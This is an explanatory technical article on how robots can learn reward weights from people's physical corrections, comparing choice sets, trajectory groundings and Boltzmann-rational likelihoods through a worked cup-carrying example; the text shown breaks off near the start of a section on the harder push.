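# Physical corrections to a robot as choices among candidate trajectories

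## How a push can be evidence about what a person wants

People who work beside a robot arm sometimes push, pull or steer it by hand. Learning from physical corrections is the part of robotics that uses this contact to find out how a person wants a task done. It belongs to reward learning, in which a robot uses what people do to estimate a numerical score, called the reward, for its possible motions. The robot has to estimate the reward because designers can rarely write down a correct one in advance, and because two people may want the same job done differently.

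A robot arm is carrying a cup from a cabinet to a table, holding it high above the table for most of the way. A person sitting nearby expects the cup to break if it slips, so they press the arm down.

### Disturbance or evidence

Robot arms most commonly respond to a push with impedance control, in which the motors behave like a spring and a damper attached to a point that moves along the planned path. The arm yields, but it pushes back harder the further the hand moves it from that point. Once the person lets go, the spring pulls the arm back and the cup rises again. If the person still wants the cup low, they have to press again each time it rises.

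Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, say that an arm that returns to its planned motion after a push is treating the push as a disturbance. The planned motion was the best one under some objective, and an arm that always returns to it never changes that objective in response to a push. They assume instead that people usually push on purpose, because they think the robot is doing something wrong. If so, the push is evidence that both the plan and the objective behind it are wrong. The robot should revise the objective and replan the rest of the motion, so that a cup the person has pushed lower stays low after they let go. The revised objective also applies in places the person never touched. An arm that has learned to stay closer to one table will stay closer to the next one, which would not follow if the push had only changed the path at that spot.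 Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, report that modern work on physical interaction generally treats corrections as communication in this way.

Losey and colleagues compared the two responses in a study with ten people and a seven-jointed arm. In one task the arm tilted a cup that should have stayed upright, in another it carried the cup too high, and in a third it passed over a laptop. The researchers chose the correct objective, showed each participant the desired motion, and asked them to correct the arm as little as possible. Participants pushed the learning arm with less force and for less time than the impedance arm, and its motions were closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm 5.10 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.70 for the impedance arm. They did not find it more predictable (4.70 against 4.90), and one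 participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

The result is clear, but the test was easy. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the arm had only one unknown quantity to learn in each task. It is harder for a robot to tell which of several things a person meant to change, and describing that problem requires some notation.

### Trajectories, features and rewards

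A trajectory ξ is the robot's whole motion from start to goal, as a sequence of states. The planned trajectory ξ_R is the one the robot was going to execute before the push. Comparing trajectories state by state would be unwieldy, so the robot summarises each one by its feature counts Φ(ξ), a short list of numbers for the aspects that matter, such as how close the cup stays to the table. For each feature, the robot scores every state and adds up the scores.

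The reward weights θ express how much the person cares about each feature. The reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum

r(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ),

which means: multiply each feature count by its weight and add the products. The person knows θ, at least in the sense of acting on it. The robot does not, and works with an estimate θ̂. Its planned trajectory is whichever ξ gives θ̂·Φ(ξ) its highest value. When a push changes θ̂, the robot repeats the search and obtains a new plan. Losey and colleagues replan the whole motion from start to goal, not just the stretch ahead of the arm's current position. If every new plan began wherever the hand had put the arm, the arm would offer no resistance, and the person could not feel where the plan was leading.

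The linear form limits what the robot can learn from a push. Losey and colleagues assume that the robot already has the right list of features. If the person presses the arm down because of something missing from that list, such as a lamp the arm keeps blocking, no value of θ can represent that reason, and the robot will attribute the push to whichever listed feature happened to change.

A robot can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ after a push. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible θ. After the push, it multiplies each of these probabilities by the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with that θ would have pushed in that way, and rescales the results so that they add to one. The two kinds of robot differ in the likelihood they use. A push is evidence about what the person wants only if it is more probable under some values of θ than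 others. Otherwise the update leaves the prior unchanged, and the push is just a disturbance.

The full planning problem includes θ, which the robot can't observe and only gets clues about. No solver can solve it exactly while a person's hand is still on the arm. Losey and colleagues therefore make three simplifications, which leave open what the likelihood should be. Their robot plans as if it were about to learn θ in the next instant, so it never moves just to provoke an informative push. It keeps one best estimate θ̂ instead of a probability for every θ, and it compares whole trajectories instead of motor commands.

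### The cup in numbers

The cup example needs only two features, closeness to the table and directness of the path, with higher scores for closer and more direct paths. The same four trajectories appear throughout. R is the planned trajectory, which is high and nearly straight. H is the trajectory the person's push leads to, which is lower and a little less direct. K is what a harder push would have produced, with the cup close to the table after a long detour. U is the result of an upward push. The robot starts with weights of (0, 1) on closeness and directness, so only directness affects how it scores a trajectory.

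| Trajectory | Closeness | Directness | Reward under (0, 1) | Reward under (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (planned) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| H (corrected) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| K (harder push) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| U (upward push) | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

R has the highest reward under the starting weights, so the robot planned it. For a person who cares equally about both features, with weights (1, 1), H is best and R comes third.

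The move from R to H raises closeness by 0.4 and lowers directness by 0.2, so a person who only wanted the cup lower could not avoid changing the directness too. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) illustrates the general problem with a robot arm that someone drags away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these changes could be the reason for it. In one experiment, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop, and none of the models tested inferred from hand-guided motions of the robot that only the laptop mattered. One model did when the person could instead move the laptop and leave the robot's motion unchanged. The researchers generated all of these corrections themselves, so the experiment shows that the ambiguity can occur but not how often ordinary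 users would run into it.

The corrected motion H may also not be the one the person would have chosen freely. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, stress that a corrected motion may only be an acceptable recovery, better than what the robot was about to do but not ideal. A likelihood for pushes therefore has to specify the options the person was choosing from.

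### The reward-rational choice model

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general method for constructing such likelihoods. The method treats any human feedback as an approximately rational choice given the reward the person has in mind. It covers demonstrations, comparisons and presses of an off switch as well as pushes, and it has two parts.

The choice set C contains the options the person is choosing from, including those they turn down. Sometimes it is explicit, as when a robot shows two motions and asks which is better. For a push it is implicit, so the robot has to assume one. According to Jeon and colleagues, an implicit set lets the robot learn from a choice among far more options than anyone could list, but the robot may assume the wrong set because it never observes the real one. Researchers disagree about the right set for a push. Some include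 only the planned and corrected trajectories, while others include every trajectory the person could have produced by pushing.

The grounding ψ turns an option into a robot trajectory. It is needed because reward belongs to trajectories, and a shove on the elbow joint has no feature counts of its own. For a push, Jeon and colleagues ground the option in the trajectory that stays closest to the planned one while keeping its start and goal and passing through the point to which the hand moved the arm. The result depends on how one measures "closest". Under ordinary distance only the touched moment would move, which leaves a spike in an otherwise unchanged path. A measure that couples each moment to its neighbours bends the whole motion smoothly. The trajectory that comes out is the corrected trajectory ξ_H, the motion the robot infers the person wanted. (Where an option fits many trajectories,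 as the words "avoid the rug" do, the model takes the average reward over them.)

With C and ψ in place, the probability that the person picks option c is

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. A person who chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational. The sum underneath is the normaliser, which makes the probabilities add to one. The number β is the rationality coefficient: at zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows they pick the best option more and more reliably.

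Dividing the formula for H by the formula for R cancels the normalisers and gives the odds of H against R as exp(β × (reward of H − reward of R)). These odds depend only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to every option's reward doesn't change them.

Putting this likelihood into Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the robot's revised opinion:

P(θ | c) ∝ P(c | θ, C) × P(θ).

The sign ∝ leaves out a second normaliser, which rescales the probabilities over all values of θ without changing their relative sizes. The normaliser inside P(c | θ, C) does change them, because the value to the person of the options they turned down depends on the weights θ. This is how the unchosen options affect what the robot learns.

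Suppose the robot considers two possibilities, (0, 1) and (1, 1), and gives the second a prior probability of 10 per cent. The choice set is the four trajectories in the table, with R standing for leaving the arm alone, and β is 10. A person with weights (1, 1) would produce H 66 per cent of the time. A person with weights (0, 1) would do so 11 per cent of the time, and would mostly not push at all. After seeing H, the robot raises its probability for (1, 1) from 10 to 41 per cent. With β at 1, the probability rises only to 12 per cent, because someone who chooses that erratically might have pushed the arm down for no reason.

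### Why an exponential, and what β means

Because so much depends on β, the origin of the exponential matters. Jeon and colleagues derive it from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough instead of holding out for the best. They represent this with one number, ε, the average amount by which the reward of the person's choices falls short of the best available. The robot assumes it knows ε and nothing else about how the person chooses.

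Many probability distributions over the options have the same average shortfall. To select one, the derivation uses the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the distribution that is as spread out as the known facts allow, so that no further assumption slips in. Writing p(c) for the probability of option c and r(c) for its reward, the task is to maximise −Σ p(c) log p(c) under two conditions: the probabilities add to one, and the average reward Σ p(c) r(c) equals the best reward minus ε. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each condition, μ to the first and β to the second, and sets the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero:

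−log p(c) − 1 + μ + β·r(c) = 0.

Solving for p(c) gives exp(β·r(c)) divided by the normaliser, so the rationality coefficient β is the multiplier on the "good enough" condition. For a given set of options and rewards, each shortfall ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. β is infinite when there is no shortfall and zero when the shortfall equals the average for a random chooser. A person who did worse than chance would have a negative β, which would reach negative infinity if they always picked the worst option.

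For a person with weights (1, 1) who faces the four cup trajectories, the correspondence runs as follows.

| β | Average shortfall ε | R | H | K | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.24 | under 0.01 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

At a β of 10, the person often ends up with K, which is 0.1 worse for them than their best option, and almost never with U, which is 0.6 worse. The model's most plausible feature is its assumption that people make mistakes, but make fewer of them when the consequences are worse.

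Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, but the derivation supports only a weaker claim. A satisficer in Simon's sense accepts an option that clears a threshold. If the threshold were 1.0, a person with weights (1, 1) might take R, H or K equally readily and would never take U. That person's choices also have an average shortfall, but they do not follow the Boltzmann formula. The equivalence holds if we replace the threshold on each choice with a condition on the average shortfall. The derivation then shows that the formula adds no assumptions to that condition, but it does not show that people choose this way.

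There are other derivations of the same formula in economics and information theory. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, collects several and adds one of his own. Many of them depend on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options don't change when other options are added or removed. The Boltzmann rule has this property because, as shown above, the normalisers cancel.

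Independence is a poor assumption when options resemble one another. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good answers to a question, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 per cent, merely because there are ten of them. The same problem arises with pushes, because a slightly harder push gives a slightly different trajectory. If the robot listed ten near-copies of K where the table has one, then at a β of 10 its prediction for H would drop from 66 to 21 per cent, although nothing about the person had changed. The robot's predictions therefore depend on how finely it divides up the options, which makes that choice part of the model.

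Independence also doesn't constrain choices between only two options, because there is no third option to add or remove. Pitis notes that any increasing function of the difference in reward would satisfy it in that case. Wang and Fitzgerald, who turn corrections into pairs of a better and a worse motion, use the normal distribution's cumulative function instead of the exponential. For pairs, choosing between these two functions is largely a matter of convenience.

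Choice data identify only the product of β and the reward weights, as Pitis points out. A person with weights (1, 1) and a β of 10 has the same choice probabilities as one with weights (10, 10) and a β of 1. This ambiguity does not affect planning, because scaling all the weights by the same positive number does not change which trajectory is best. But a value of β is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed, and for the cup that scale is the one in the tables above. Most methods pick a value of β and keep it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns training language models on people's preferences between outputs, describes a fixed β as the standard approach there and proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each judgement. The same idea applied to pushes would make a hurried shove count for less than a careful one.

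### When a choice becomes a set of inequalities

As β grows without limit, the probability of any option but the best falls to zero. The likelihood stops grading the possible values of θ and starts sorting them. A value survives if the chosen option is at least as good as every other option in the set, and the robot discards it otherwise:

r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in C.

Suppose the reward is linear and the person always chooses the trajectory with the higher reward. Each choice then gives an inequality on a difference in feature counts, θ·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0, where ξ_H is the trajectory the person chose and ξ′ is the one they turned down. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) uses this limit to express demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in the same form. It measures the remaining uncertainty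 by the volume of the set of weight vectors θ, of length at most one, that satisfy every inequality so far.

For the cup, write the weights as (a, b), with a for closeness and b for directness. The person chose H, and each option they turned down supplies one condition:

- H over R: 0.4a ≥ 0.2b, so closeness matters at least half as much as directness.
- H over K: 0.4b ≥ 0.3a, so closeness matters at most 1.33 times as much as directness.
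- H over U: 0.6a ≥ 0, so the person does not object to the cup being near the table.

The robot's starting weights (0, 1) fail the first condition. A single push narrows the possible weight directions to a wedge about 27 degrees wide, or about 7 per cent of the full circle, which contains the weights (1, 1).

This precision comes from assuming that people make no errors. If the person meant to produce K and their arm tired halfway, the inequalities would exclude their true weights, and no later push could restore them. With a finite β, the robot would only have lowered the probability of those weights, and further pushes could raise it again. The inequalities are still the easiest way to see what each option in the choice set contributes. Here the condition against U is redundant because the other two imply it. Only the condition against K sets an upper limit on the weight on closeness. Without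 K in the choice set, the robot would have accepted any weight on closeness that was at least half the weight on directness.

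## What a person who pushes could have done instead

Whether K belongs in the choice set depends on what the person was choosing when they pressed the arm down. They may have been choosing a force, a new position for the arm, or a new route for the cup. Each possibility implies a different set of rejected options, and researchers have built likelihoods on all three.

### A choice among forces

The most literal answer is that the person chose how hard to push, and in which direction, at one instant. Losey and colleagues start from this answer. Write u_h for the push, expressed as the extra torque it puts on each joint, u_r for the torque from the motors, and x for the arm's current position and speed. The probability of the push is then

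P(u_h | x, u_r, θ) = exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ)) / ∫ exp(Q(x, u_r + ũ; θ)) dũ,

where the integral runs over every torque ũ the person could have applied. Q is a long-run value. It adds up the reward from this instant to the end of the task, on the assumption that the arm moves under the combined torque now and behaves as well as possible afterwards. Zero torque is among the options, so the person is also turning down the chance to leave the arm alone.

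Because Q covers everything that follows the push, the robot can in principle learn about any feature the push affects, now or later. It can even learn where the person wants the cup, since a shove towards a different table has a high value only if they want it there.

The formula assumes that the robot behaves well after the push. If that were true, a person would gain very little by pushing, because the robot would soon correct its own mistake. The available torques differ in value only by what one instant of motion is worth, so the likelihood is nearly flat and a single instant of contact barely changes the robot's beliefs. The formula also takes a lot of computation, because the robot needs a separate Q for every θ it considers, and each Q requires solving the planning problem again. Losey and colleagues therefore keep the formula as a definition of the problem but in practice replace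 it with a choice among trajectories.

### Turning a push into a trajectory

To make that replacement, the robot needs a grounding for the push. Losey and colleagues use

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_h.

U_h is a list with one entry for each moment of the motion: the person's torque u_h at the moment of contact and zeros everywhere else. The matrix A defines the distance between trajectories, and multiplying U_h by its inverse spreads the torque over the other moments. The positive number μ sets how far a given push bends the path.

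The formula comes from *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017). Losey and O'Malley wanted an arm that changes its path in response to a push, without learning rewards. They looked for the lowest-energy change of path that keeps the start and goal fixed, and they made its shape adjustable so that a designer can decide how much control the person gets. In later simulations by Losey and colleagues, a point robot had to learn to keep a cup away from a laptop. A robot that only bent its path needed more corrections than one that also used each bent path to revise its reward weights.

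A common choice for A measures changes in velocity. Its diagonal entries are 2, the entries beside the diagonal are −1, and the rest are 0. With this choice, the deviation from the plan is greatest at the moment of contact and shrinks linearly to zero at the start and the goal. If a person turns a joint by 10 degrees halfway through the motion, that joint is 5 degrees away from the plan at the quarter and three-quarter points of the corrected trajectory. The arm has already passed the quarter point by the time of the push, so that part of ξ_H describes what the person would have liked the arm to do earlier.

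The formula assumes that a person who pushes the arm wants to keep the same start, goal and timing, and wants the arm to move in the direction of the push. It also assumes that a push twice as hard means they want twice the change, and that they want the arm's position at neighbouring moments to change by amounts the designer fixed in advance through A, whatever the reason for the push. Someone who lifts the cup over a vase and wants it to come straight down again cannot express this with one push, because the grounding turns the lift into a long, gentle rise. The formula also treats every push as a request to change the path, even when the person grabbed the arm to steady themselves.

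Jeon and colleagues ground a displacement Δq, a change in the arm's joint angles, in place of a force. The difference matters because the effect of a force depends on when the person applies it. On a path of ten steps with μ set to 1 and the velocity measure, one unit of torque halfway along moves the touched point by 2.5 units. The same torque one step after the start moves it by 0.9. With a displacement, the touched point moves by Δq in either case. (Jeon and colleagues abbreviate their rule to ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq, which needs rescaling before the path actually passes through the new position.)

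### How far the change should spread

A push supplies one point of the corrected trajectory, and the robot fills in the rest. *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2019) treats this as function estimation. The planned trajectory is the current estimate, the corrected position is a new data point, and the robot changes the estimate as little as it can while fitting that point. Different ways of measuring the size of the change give different groundings, and the formula above is one of them.

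Ordinary Euclidean distance is at one end of the family, and under it only the touched moment moves. Ashesh Jain and colleagues used it in their 2013 and 2015 work on teaching manipulation tasks. Zhang and Dragan think it is reasonable for a path defined by a few widely spaced positions, called waypoints, but not for a smooth path with many, where it produces a jerk that the person is unlikely to have wanted. The velocity measure spreads the change over the whole motion. A bell-shaped weighting called a Gaussian kernel falls between the two, and the designer can adjust its width so that the change reaches a few neighbouring moments or nearly all of them.

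The researchers compared these options in simulated rooms, generating 25 for each combination of number of objects and number of object types. The simulated person always corrected the waypoint where the plan was furthest from the ideal path. In rooms with few objects, spreading the change widely gave better motions. In cluttered rooms, wide spreading often carried the path past objects unrelated to the correction, and the robot made inferences about those objects too. Narrower spreading did better there. The velocity measure compared well with the Euclidean one except in rooms with both heavy clutter and many types of object.

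They then asked 26 students to teach a seven-jointed arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop. Each student used both the Euclidean and the velocity grounding, with up to five corrections each. The velocity grounding led to motions that better met the intended objective (p < 0.0001), though the advantage was clear in one table layout and marginal in the other. Students also rated its corrected trajectories as closer to what they had in mind.

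This is direct evidence that people do not usually mean to move a single point, and it is the best support for the smooth groundings. It doesn't show that the velocity measure is the right one, since the students compared it with only one alternative. The researchers showed every student the ideal motion beforehand, so the ratings measure how well a grounding recovers a path the student had just seen. A person with only a vague wish for the cup to be lower may have no full path in mind. Zhang and Dragan say their method's main limitation is that it must commit to one measure, and they suggest that a robot might learn the measure from the person.

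### A choice among corrected trajectories, with a price on effort

Once a push has become a trajectory, the robot can treat the person as having chosen that trajectory from among all others. Losey and colleagues use the likelihood

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) / ∫ exp(θ·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²) dξ,

where the integral runs over every trajectory ξ that the person might have preferred. β does not appear because it is set to 1, which leaves the sizes of θ and λ to determine how decisive the person is. The term with λ is the effort penalty. It lowers the score of a trajectory in proportion to its squared distance from the planned one, so of two equally good trajectories the person is more likely to pick the nearer.

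The penalty was originally on force. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017), the earlier version of this work, includes the term −λ‖u_h‖² in the reward so that the robot does the task without relying on the person's help. The derivation then replaces the squared force with the squared distance between trajectories. The two are proportional for pushes at the same moment, because the grounding is linear, but not for pushes at different moments. In the ten-step example, a push halfway along bends much more of the path than an equally hard push at the first step, so its penalty is about 7.5 times as large.

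The effort penalty changes what the robot can conclude from the cup. Suppose K is twice as far from R as H is, so that in units where H's squared distance is 1, K's is 4. Suppose also that λ is 0.1, the person makes no errors, the weight on directness is fixed at 1, and the weight on closeness is a.

- Preferring H to R now requires 0.4a − 0.2 ≥ 0.1, so a is at least 0.75. Without the penalty the bound was 0.5.
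- Preferring H to K now requires 0.3a ≤ 0.4 + 0.3, so a is at most 2.33. Without the penalty the bound was 1.33.

Counting the effort of pushing raises both bounds. A person who pushes must care enough to justify the effort, and a person who stops at H may have wanted K, but not enough to push harder. Ordinary choices cannot reveal the overall size of the weights, but the effort gives the robot some information about it, because doubling every weight makes the effort smaller in comparison. This information is only as good as the value of λ, which the designer has to supply.

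Losey and colleagues checked how much they lost by giving up the choice among torques. They used a point robot moving in a plane, with only two candidate values for the weight on closeness to the table, so that they could solve a version of the original problem with long-run values. When the simulated person chose torques according to the long-run formula, the robot that used that formula had a normalised regret (the reward lost compared with the ideal motion) of 0.55, and the robot that used bent trajectories had 0.62. The second robot also kept a single best estimate instead of a probability for each candidate weight, so the gap covers both simplifications. The gap is small, but a point robot with one unknown weight is a much easier case than a seven-joint arm with several features.

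### Why one push has two entries in the same table

Jeon and colleagues list the choice set and grounding for each kind of feedback they discuss. A push appears twice in the list, as "corrections" and as "improvement".

Under "corrections", the options are all the displacements Δq that the person could have given the arm at that moment. The smooth bending described above grounds each one in a trajectory. On this local-set reading, the person turned down every other bend they could have made in the path by moving the arm differently. The set includes H, K, U and R, where R corresponds to no displacement. If the person chose H over K, the robot learns that they didn't want the cup all the way down. It cannot learn about changes that no single displacement produces, such as a path that rises first and then dips. The set also has no effort penalty, so the model doesn't count a harder push against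 an option.

Under "improvement", which is the pairwise reading, the only options are the planned trajectory and the improved one. Both are already trajectories, so no grounding is needed. The person turned down only R, so K no longer sets an upper limit on the weight of closeness. The entry is based on work by Jain and colleagues, in which the person supplies a better trajectory than the robot's own. Jeon and colleagues note that the comparison is their own interpretation, and that Jain's method actually treats the improved trajectory as a demonstration and takes one small learning step towards it.

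There are two entries because the physical act does not show which alternatives the person was considering. Under the local-set reading, the person chose the size and direction of the change, while under the pairwise reading they knew only that the result was an improvement. Which is more believable depends on the situation. Someone who carefully lowers a cup to a particular height has probably considered other heights, and someone who knocks the arm away from a laptop in alarm probably hasn't.

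The cautious reading is still in use. Larian and colleagues compare the corrected trajectory with the robot's own, so each correction contributes a single inequality on the weights. Wang and Fitzgerald compare the correction only with the part of the plan that the arm had not yet carried out. They also try a stricter version that divides both motions into 30 matching points and assumes the corrected motion is better at every point. That assumption fails whenever a person accepts a worse stretch to get a better one later.

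A pair can also consist of single actions instead of trajectories. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares the person's action with the robot's at the moment of intervention and requires the person's to have the higher long-run value. When the robot's current value estimates rank them the other way, the method lowers its estimates for the moves that led up to the intervention. This is the choice among forces, limited to two options, so the number of alternatives can be decided separately from how they are scored.

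### Why the robot learns nothing about the goal

In Jeon and colleagues' illustration, a robot crosses a small grid with a rug in it, and the reward has three features: avoiding the rug, not getting it dirty, and reaching the goal. The robot learns something about all three from a demonstration, but only about the rug and the dirt from a correction.

The smooth grounding keeps the end of the path in place, so every displacement leads to a trajectory that reaches the goal. If θ_g is the weight on reaching the goal, every option's reward contains the same term θ_g, which cancels out of the choice probabilities. The push is equally likely whether the person values the goal highly, doesn't care about it or wants to avoid it, so it doesn't change the robot's beliefs about θ_g. A demonstration can change those beliefs because its alternatives include paths that never reach the goal. A correction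 could too if the person also had the option of stopping the robot.

Someone who wants the cup on a different table may drag the arm firmly towards that table, but the robot will infer that they prefer a route that passes it on the way to the original table.

The limitation comes from the grounding and does not apply to every kind of correction. In Wang and Fitzgerald's data, the person supplies the rest of the motion from the point of intervention, so it can end somewhere new. The researchers scored candidate goals on a one-centimetre grid and found that pairs of a corrected motion and the motion it replaced were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal.

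Any feature that is the same for every option cancels out. Ngui and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a cup kept away from a laptop when both are on the table. Moving the arm alone doesn't change the distance between them, so no push can express that preference. The paper proposes letting the person move the objects instead of pushing the robot, which adds options where that distance differs.

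### Reading a push as a demonstration

The largest set contains every trajectory the robot could have followed, as if the person had taken hold of the arm and guided it all the way. Jeon and colleagues use this set for demonstrations, and it includes paths that miss the goal. A narrower set contains only paths from the start to the goal, so the goal's value cancels as before. With either set, the robot assumes that ξ_H is about the best motion the person could think of and that they rejected every other path in the set.

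This is too strong for a push. A fifth trajectory, S, could take the cup low early on and keep it there, with closeness 0.8 and directness 0.65. No single push on R produces S, but a person could show it by guiding the arm throughout. A person with weights (1, 1) would value S at 1.45 and H at 1.3. If the robot includes S among the rejected options and assumes the person makes no errors, preferring H to S requires the weight on closeness to be at most a quarter of the weight on directness. Preferring H to R requires it to be at least half. Together with the condition against U, these leave only weights of zero, so the robot cannot explain an ordinary push. With a finite β it could still explain the push, but it would underestimate how much the person cares about closeness.

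The advantage of the demonstration set is that the robot needs no model of what a push can do. The set suits corrections in which the person actually takes over, and becomes less suitable as the contact gets shorter.

### What it means to weight the alternatives equally

Before accounting for rewards, the choice formula treats every option as equally likely, so two options each have a probability of one half. With a continuous range of options, the probabilities depend on what the robot counts, which differs between the sets. This happens, for example, with an arm that has seven joints and a motion with 100 adjustable waypoints.

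| Choice set | What the person turned down | Numbers needed to specify one option |
|---|---|---|
| Torques at one instant | Every other push, including none | 7 |
| Corrected trajectories with an effort penalty | Every other motion, with distant ones less likely | 700 |
| Displacements, spread smoothly (local-set reading) | Every other bend from the same moment | 7 |
| Planned and corrected trajectory (pairwise reading) | The planned trajectory | None, as there are two options |
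| All trajectories, as for a demonstration | Every other motion | 700 |

The displacements map to a small subset of all trajectories, those that differ from the plan by one smooth bend of a fixed shape. Suppose a single joint has ten adjustable waypoints, and none can move more than 10 degrees either way. If all displacements are equally likely, there is a one in ten chance that the whole path stays within 1 degree of the plan, close enough that a person would describe the motion as "nearly what the robot was doing". If all trajectories are equally likely and each waypoint varies separately, the chance is one in ten billion.

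Most trajectories in the larger space are also jagged, because nothing ties one waypoint to the next. The effort penalty reduces this problem without removing it. When the reward weights are all zero, the likelihood is a bell curve centred on the planned trajectory, with an average squared distance from it of n/(2λ), where n is the number of joints times the number of waypoints. If the designer doubles the number of waypoints for the same motion and leaves λ unchanged, the typical rejected option moves further from the plan. If the penalty uses ordinary distance, that option is also still jagged. Almost anyone would reject a jittery path, so the robot learns little about the table when this person rejects one.

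Torques and displacements take the same number of values to describe, but weighting all torques equally is different from weighting all displacements equally. The same range of torques produces a wide range of bends in the middle of the motion and a narrow one near its ends, whereas a fixed range of displacements moves the touched point by the same amounts at any time. The set of torques also includes combinations that no single hand could produce, because one hand in one place can apply only a force in three directions and a twist about three axes, which gives six quantities for seven joints. If the robot measures torque 100 times a second, a one-second push counts as 100 choices, but the local-set reading can treat it as one.

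Jeon and colleagues' derivation of the choice formula defines how spread out a distribution is relative to a "base measure" over the options, which the designer has to choose. When β is zero, the model's prediction is that measure. For pushes, the designer therefore has to decide what a person does to a robot arm when they have no preference about the result. A continuous measure over torques or displacements gives zero probability to any exact value, including the one that stands for leaving the arm alone, so the model oddly implies that everyone always pushes at least slightly.

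## How the assumed alternatives change the weight update

A robot that keeps a single best estimate θ̂ of the reward weights updates it after each push, and the choice set affects both the direction and the size of the update. The usual method is to step along the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction in which a small change of weights raises the probability of the observed push fastest. The cup figures below, and all derivations without a named source, were worked out for this reference.

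### The gradient for any finite set

With a linear reward, the logarithm of the choice formula is

log P(ξ_H | θ, C) = β·θ·Φ(ξ_H) − log Σ exp(β·θ·Φ(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ in the choice set. Differentiating the first term with respect to θ gives β·Φ(ξ_H). In the second term, each trajectory contributes β·Φ(ξ′) multiplied by its share of the sum, and that share is the probability P(ξ′) that the person would have chosen it. The gradient is therefore

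β(Φ(ξ_H) − E[Φ]), where E[Φ] = Σ P(ξ′)·Φ(ξ′).

E[Φ] is the average of the feature counts over the choice set, with each option weighted by its probability under the robot's current weights. It is the robot's prediction of what the person would do. If the corrected trajectory has more of a feature than the robot predicted, the weight on that feature goes up, and if it has less, the weight goes down. An effort penalty changes the probabilities in the average but leaves the form of the gradient alone, because the penalty does not depend on θ. (For a continuous set the sum becomes an integral, which the robot has to approximate.)

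The same gradient can also be written as a sum over the options the person turned down:

β Σ P(ξ′)·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ′)).

Each rejected option contributes its difference from the corrected trajectory to the update, scaled by how likely the robot thought the person was to choose that option. An option the robot considered very unlikely adds almost nothing, however bad it is.

### The pairwise reading

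If the set contains only ξ_R and ξ_H, a single rejected option remains and the gradient becomes

β(1 − P(ξ_H))·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).

The robot always moves its weights along the feature difference between the corrected and planned trajectories, and its current beliefs affect only the length of the step. The factor 1 − P(ξ_H) scales the step. It is close to one when the robot was sure that the person would leave the arm alone, and it shrinks towards zero as the robot comes to believe that the corrected trajectory ξ_H is better.

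For the cup, the feature difference between H and R is (0.4, −0.2), with closeness first and directness second. With starting weights of (0, 1) and a β of 1, the robot gives H a 45 per cent chance of being chosen over R, so the factor is 0.55. With starting weights of (1, 1) the factor would be 0.45, and with (10, 10) it would be 0.12. The linear update rule adds a fixed multiple of the feature difference, so its step for this pair has the same length whatever the starting weights.

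### One push, three updates

In the local-set reading, the average is over everything the person could have done by moving the arm differently. The four trajectories R, H, K and U stand in for that set here. With a β of 1 and starting weights of (0, 1), the robot's probabilities are 31 per cent for R, 26 per cent each for H and U, and 17 per cent for K. The average feature counts are (0.372, 0.694). Subtracting them from H's counts of (0.6, 0.7) gives a step of (0.228, 0.006).

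| Update, with step size 1 | Change in closeness weight | Change in directness weight | Step sizes that make H the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear update rule | +0.400 | −0.200 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Pair (R and H) | +0.220 | −0.110 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| All four trajectories | +0.228 | +0.006 | 2.2 to 6.1 |

All three updates raise the weight on closeness, and the pair and the set of four raise it by nearly the same amount. The linear rule and the pair also lower the robot's estimate of how much the person cares about a direct path, while the set of four leaves that estimate almost unchanged.

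The last column shows how the assumed alternatives affect the choice of step size. Suppose the robot takes one step and then replans, choosing the best of the four trajectories. If the step is too short, the robot keeps R. If it is too long, the robot overshoots to K and puts the cup lower than the person did. With the pair, the longest step that gives H is twice the shortest. With all four, it is 2.7 times the shortest, so a designer who has to guess the step size has more room for error.

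### What the harder push contributes

The sum over rejected options shows where the difference in directness comes from.

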